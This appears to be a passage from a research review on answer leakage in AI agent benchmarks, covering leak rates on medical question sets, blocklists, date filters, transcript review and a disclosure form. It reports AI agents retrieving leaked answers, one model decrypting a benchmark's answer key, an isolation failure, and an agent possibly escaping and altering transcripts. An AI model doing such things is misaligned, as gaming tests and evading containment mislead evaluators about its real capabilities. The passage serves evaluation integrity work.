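They ran an open agent, Tongyi Deep Research, on six sets of medical and biological questions. The table counts only explicit answer leakage.

| Benchmark | Questions | Answer found | Accuracy without search | Accuracy with search |
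|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 24.3% | 72.5% | 87.3% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 544 | 7.7% | 92.0% | 94.9% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 3.0% | 73.2% | 76.2% |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 2.7% | 89.0% | 91.3% |
| HLE-149 | 149 | 2.0% | 15.4% | 24.8% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 0.9% | 28.5% | 40.6% |

Wang and colleagues report that leakage can inflate scores by up to 4 percentage points. The figure comes from HLE-149, a checked selection from Humanity's Last Exam, where the agent scored 24.8% overall but 20.8% on questions without metadata leakage. However, the agent found the answers to only three of the 149 questions, so the explicit leaks they detected can't have added more than about 2 points. The 20.8% is also based on 77 questions, so its margin of error is about 9 points. On MedQA and MedMCQA, accuracy was higher on the questions without metadata leakage than overall.

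The estimate is better for MedMCQA, where the agent found 507 answers. It got about 95% of those questions right and 85% of the others. If the two groups were equally hard, the leaks added about 2.5 of the 15 points the agent gained from searching. Wang and colleagues could have tested this assumption by blocking the leaking pages and rerunning the questions, but they didn't. On MedXpertQA, the agent gained 12 points from searching although it found fewer than 1% of the answers. Unless the detector missed a great many leaks, most of that gain came from ordinary research.

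Leak rates vary widely between agents. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing the question and its answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, Step Deep Research for 9 and Valyu Deep Research for none. Gemini scored 97% without search and 99% with it, so the leaks can't have helped it much. Valyu appears to search curated sources such as PubMed, a database of medical papers, instead of the general web. This did not prevent leaks on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed abstracts. The leak rate there was 65% according to the paper's appendix, or 78% according to its main text.

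### Does the score follow the leaked answer?

An agent that retrieves an answer may ignore it or already know it. To test this, Luo and Peng (2026), in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, gave three open models 135 questions, each in three versions. The first version had only the permitted sources, the second added the correct answer to a source, and the third added a wrong answer in the same place and with the same wording.

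The models scored 19.1 to 25.9 percentage points higher with the correct answer than with the wrong one, so they used what they found. This gap somewhat overstates the benefit of a leak, because a wrong answer can also mislead a model that would otherwise have been right.

The leak also hid a difference between models. With only the permitted sources, Qwen2.5-32B scored 5.0 points higher than Qwen2.5-14B. When both had access to the correct answer, the larger model scored 0.6 points lower, too small a difference to show that the order had reversed. A leak can therefore distort a comparison even if every model has the same access to it.

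### Cleaning, isolation and blocklists

The simplest control is to remove answers from the test environment before the run. For a coding task, the evaluator deletes the commits made after the bug report and searches the remaining files for solutions. Angulo and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which restricting access to later commits lowered scores.

Cutting off the network prevents web searches. This suits a mathematics test or a self-contained coding task, but not a test of web research. In experiments by Han and colleagues, turning off search lowered Sonar Deep Research's score on Humanity's Last Exam by about two thirds, and most of that drop was presumably unrelated to leaks. Wang and colleagues suggest giving all agents the same closed collection of sources instead. The evaluator still has to keep the benchmark and its source texts out of that collection, as the PubMedQA result shows.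 The test also no longer measures how well an agent uses the live web.

Isolation can fail, as it did in July 2026 during an evaluation of OpenAI agents. Encryption has also failed, with Claude Opus 4.6 decrypting BrowseComp's answer key during a test, according to OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026).

If the agent needs the web, the evaluator can block particular sites. Anthropic published the list of 27 patterns it used for Claude Opus 4.6 on Humanity's Last Exam. The search tools reject any page whose address contains one. Some patterns cover whole sites, including Hugging Face and the homework site Course Hero. Others cover a single paper, blog post or discussion thread, presumably because someone found a leak there.

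A list like this blocks everything on Hugging Face, including pages an agent could legitimately use, but it doesn't block a new copy of the questions at an unlisted address. Han and colleagues found that blocking Hugging Face lowered overall scores only modestly, and they suspect that other sites leak too. They recommend combining several filters and also searching the retrieved text for the wording of the questions.

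Another option is to allow only pages from before the benchmark's release. When Han and colleagues did this with Perplexity's date filter, scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA fell, but the filter relies on page metadata, which can be missing. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues tested the date filters of Google and DuckDuckGo. They searched for answers to forecasting questions about past events and limited the results to earlier pages. For 71% of the questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo, at least one page still contained major later information. The pages directly revealed the answer for 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo.

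These leaks greatly improved the forecasts. El Lahib and colleagues scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. The score was 0.10 with the leaking pages and 0.24 without them, barely better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. Date filters alone are therefore too weak for such tests.

### Reading transcripts and rerunning questions

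Evaluators can also look for leaks after the run, because the transcript records the agent's searches, the pages it opened and often its reasoning. Reading thousands of transcripts by hand takes too long. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes using a language model to review them instead. For each benchmark, the reviewing model gets a list of known ways to cheat, with examples of what does and doesn't count, and an "other" category for anything new.

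Wang and colleagues used DeepSeek V4 Pro to detect explicit answer leaks. On 160 Medbullets questions that people had also checked, it found 83% of the leaks and raised no false alarms. On MedQA, about 95% of the cases it flagged were real leaks. Checking all 6,803 questions cost $221, or about 3 cents each, compared with $384 for running the main agent.

Luo and Peng show how a reviewer could miss a leak. When they split the answer between two sources, so that neither was enough alone, models still scored 11.8 and 14.6 points higher with the correct answer than with the wrong one. A detector that examined one source at a time did worse than guessing, with AUCs of 0.376 and 0.142. The detector compared only words, so a language model that reads the whole transcript might do better.

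Once a reviewer confirms a leak, the evaluator has to decide how to score the question. For Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 review every transcript, checked the flagged ones by hand, and marked the confirmed cases wrong. An improved review later found three more cases, and the score fell from 53.1% to 53.0%.

On BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that require browsing the web, Anthropic reran the affected questions. Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 86.81% in a version that coordinates several agents, or 1,099 correct answers. The improved review flagged 11 solutions. Anthropic added the leaking pages to its blocklist and ran those 11 questions again, and the model still got 8 right. That left 1,096 correct answers, or 86.57%. Other scoring rules would have given different results:

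| Treatment of the 11 questions | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them as correct | 1,099/1,266 | 86.81% |
| Mark them all wrong | 1,088/1,266 | 85.94% |
| Leave them out | 1,088/1,255 | 86.69% |
| Block the leaks and rerun them | 1,096/1,266 | 86.57% |

Marking them all wrong would have lowered the score by 0.87 points instead of 0.24, mostly by penalising the model for questions it could answer without the leak. Rerunning is fairer and keeps all the questions, but it needs a working blocklist, and a second attempt can turn out differently by chance.

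Anthropic didn't apply this rule consistently. In its best single-agent run, the review flagged three solutions, and Anthropic marked them wrong without rerunning them, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. It didn't recheck the other single-agent runs. Both corrections are tiny, but they cover only the leaks Anthropic's own review found.

### Why each run needs its own record

Benchmark authors can report whether they published the answers or added a canary string, but they can't predict whether someone else's agent will find the answers later. That depends on the agent, its tools, the network settings and what is online that day. The MedQA leak rates of 0%, 9% and 60% all came from the same 100 questions. Angulo and colleagues therefore argue that each reported score should include a record of this kind of contamination. They don't count telling the model not to look up answers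 as a control, because it depends on the model complying.

Their disclosure form has four fields. Strata are results for subgroups of questions, and the elicitation budget describes the test software, the computing allowance and the number of attempts. The third field covers controls on each of the five routes of contamination, and the fourth states whether others can generate new questions by the same procedure. Here is their example for a clinical genetics test, slightly shortened:

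| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Strata | Four published groups, each with its size and margin of error |
| Elicitation budget | Fixed software version, one attempt, no retrieval |
| Direct | Controlled: answers to the scored questions withheld, canary string added |
| Derivative | Not controlled: questions come from public case reports |
| Temporal | Unknown: nobody outside can verify the training cutoffs |
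| Distributional | Not controlled, by design |
| Acquired | Controlled: network off, transcripts reviewed, no boundary monitoring |
| Regeneration | No generator published |

The "acquired" entry breaks the form's rules. Boundary monitoring means checking from outside the run that the agent stayed in its environment. Without it, the entry should be "unknown", because an agent that got out might also have altered the transcript. The program that comes with the form flags this mistake, but it can't detect a false statement, since evaluators fill in the form themselves.

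Evaluators can answer "unknown" for any route, but they should say whether they couldn't check, didn't check or can't disclose the result. This makes the form easier to complete honestly, especially for closed models.

Angulo and colleagues also audited how much evaluators already disclose. They included 38 of the 41 documents they sampled: 12 system cards, 19 benchmark papers and 7 reports by outside evaluators. Two people who hadn't helped design the categories coded the first capability score in each document. Only 5% of the documents fully reported controls on direct contamination, and none addressed all five routes. Of the 21 documents in which the model could access anything beyond its own weights, one fully reported controls on finding answers during the run.

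The audit's two coders often disagreed. Their kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance, ranged from 0.00 to 0.35 across the eight items. The two values of 0.00 are misleading, because hardly any document mentioned those controls and the coders mostly agreed on that. But on the item about answers found during the run, they gave the same code only 55% of the time, and many of their disagreements were about whether the item applied.

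The exact percentages are therefore uncertain. Coding only the first score also misses some disclosures, such as a system card's description of a blocklist for Humanity's Last Exam when the card's first score is for another benchmark. Still, a few disputed codes are unlikely to change the finding that no document covered all five routes.

### Access, effect, cost and evidence

All of these controls work with black-box access to the model, but the evaluator must control the environment or the search tool, or have the full transcripts. Commercial research agents often show only a summary and a list of pages, so the evaluator cannot do a thorough review.

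Blocklists reach level 3 because Han and colleagues measured their effect on unstaged leaks. They fall short of level 4 because Luo and Peng staged a leak but didn't test a real blocklist against it. For date filters and transcript review, the levels rate the evidence on how well they exclude or detect leaks.

| Control | Access needed | Measured effect | Main cost | Evidence level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
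| Cleaning the environment | Control of the test files | Lower scores without later commits, according to Angulo and colleagues | Checking every task's files | 3 |
| Cutting off the network | Control of the environment | None separable from the loss of legitimate search | Can't test web research | 1 |
| Blocklist | Control of the search tool | About 15 points lower on leaked questions | Constant updates; loses some useful pages | 3 |
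| Date filter | A search tool with this option | Let major leaks through for 71% to 81% of forecasting questions | Loses legitimate newer pages | 3 |
| Transcript review by a model | Full transcripts | Found 83% of answer leaks in one check | About 3 cents per question, plus human checks | 3 |
| Blocking leaks and rerunning | Transcripts and control of the search tool | Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 86.81% to 86.57% on BrowseComp | A new run of each flagged question | 3 |
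| Disclosure form | The evaluator's own records | None on scores | Some time for each score; readers can't verify the entries | 1 |
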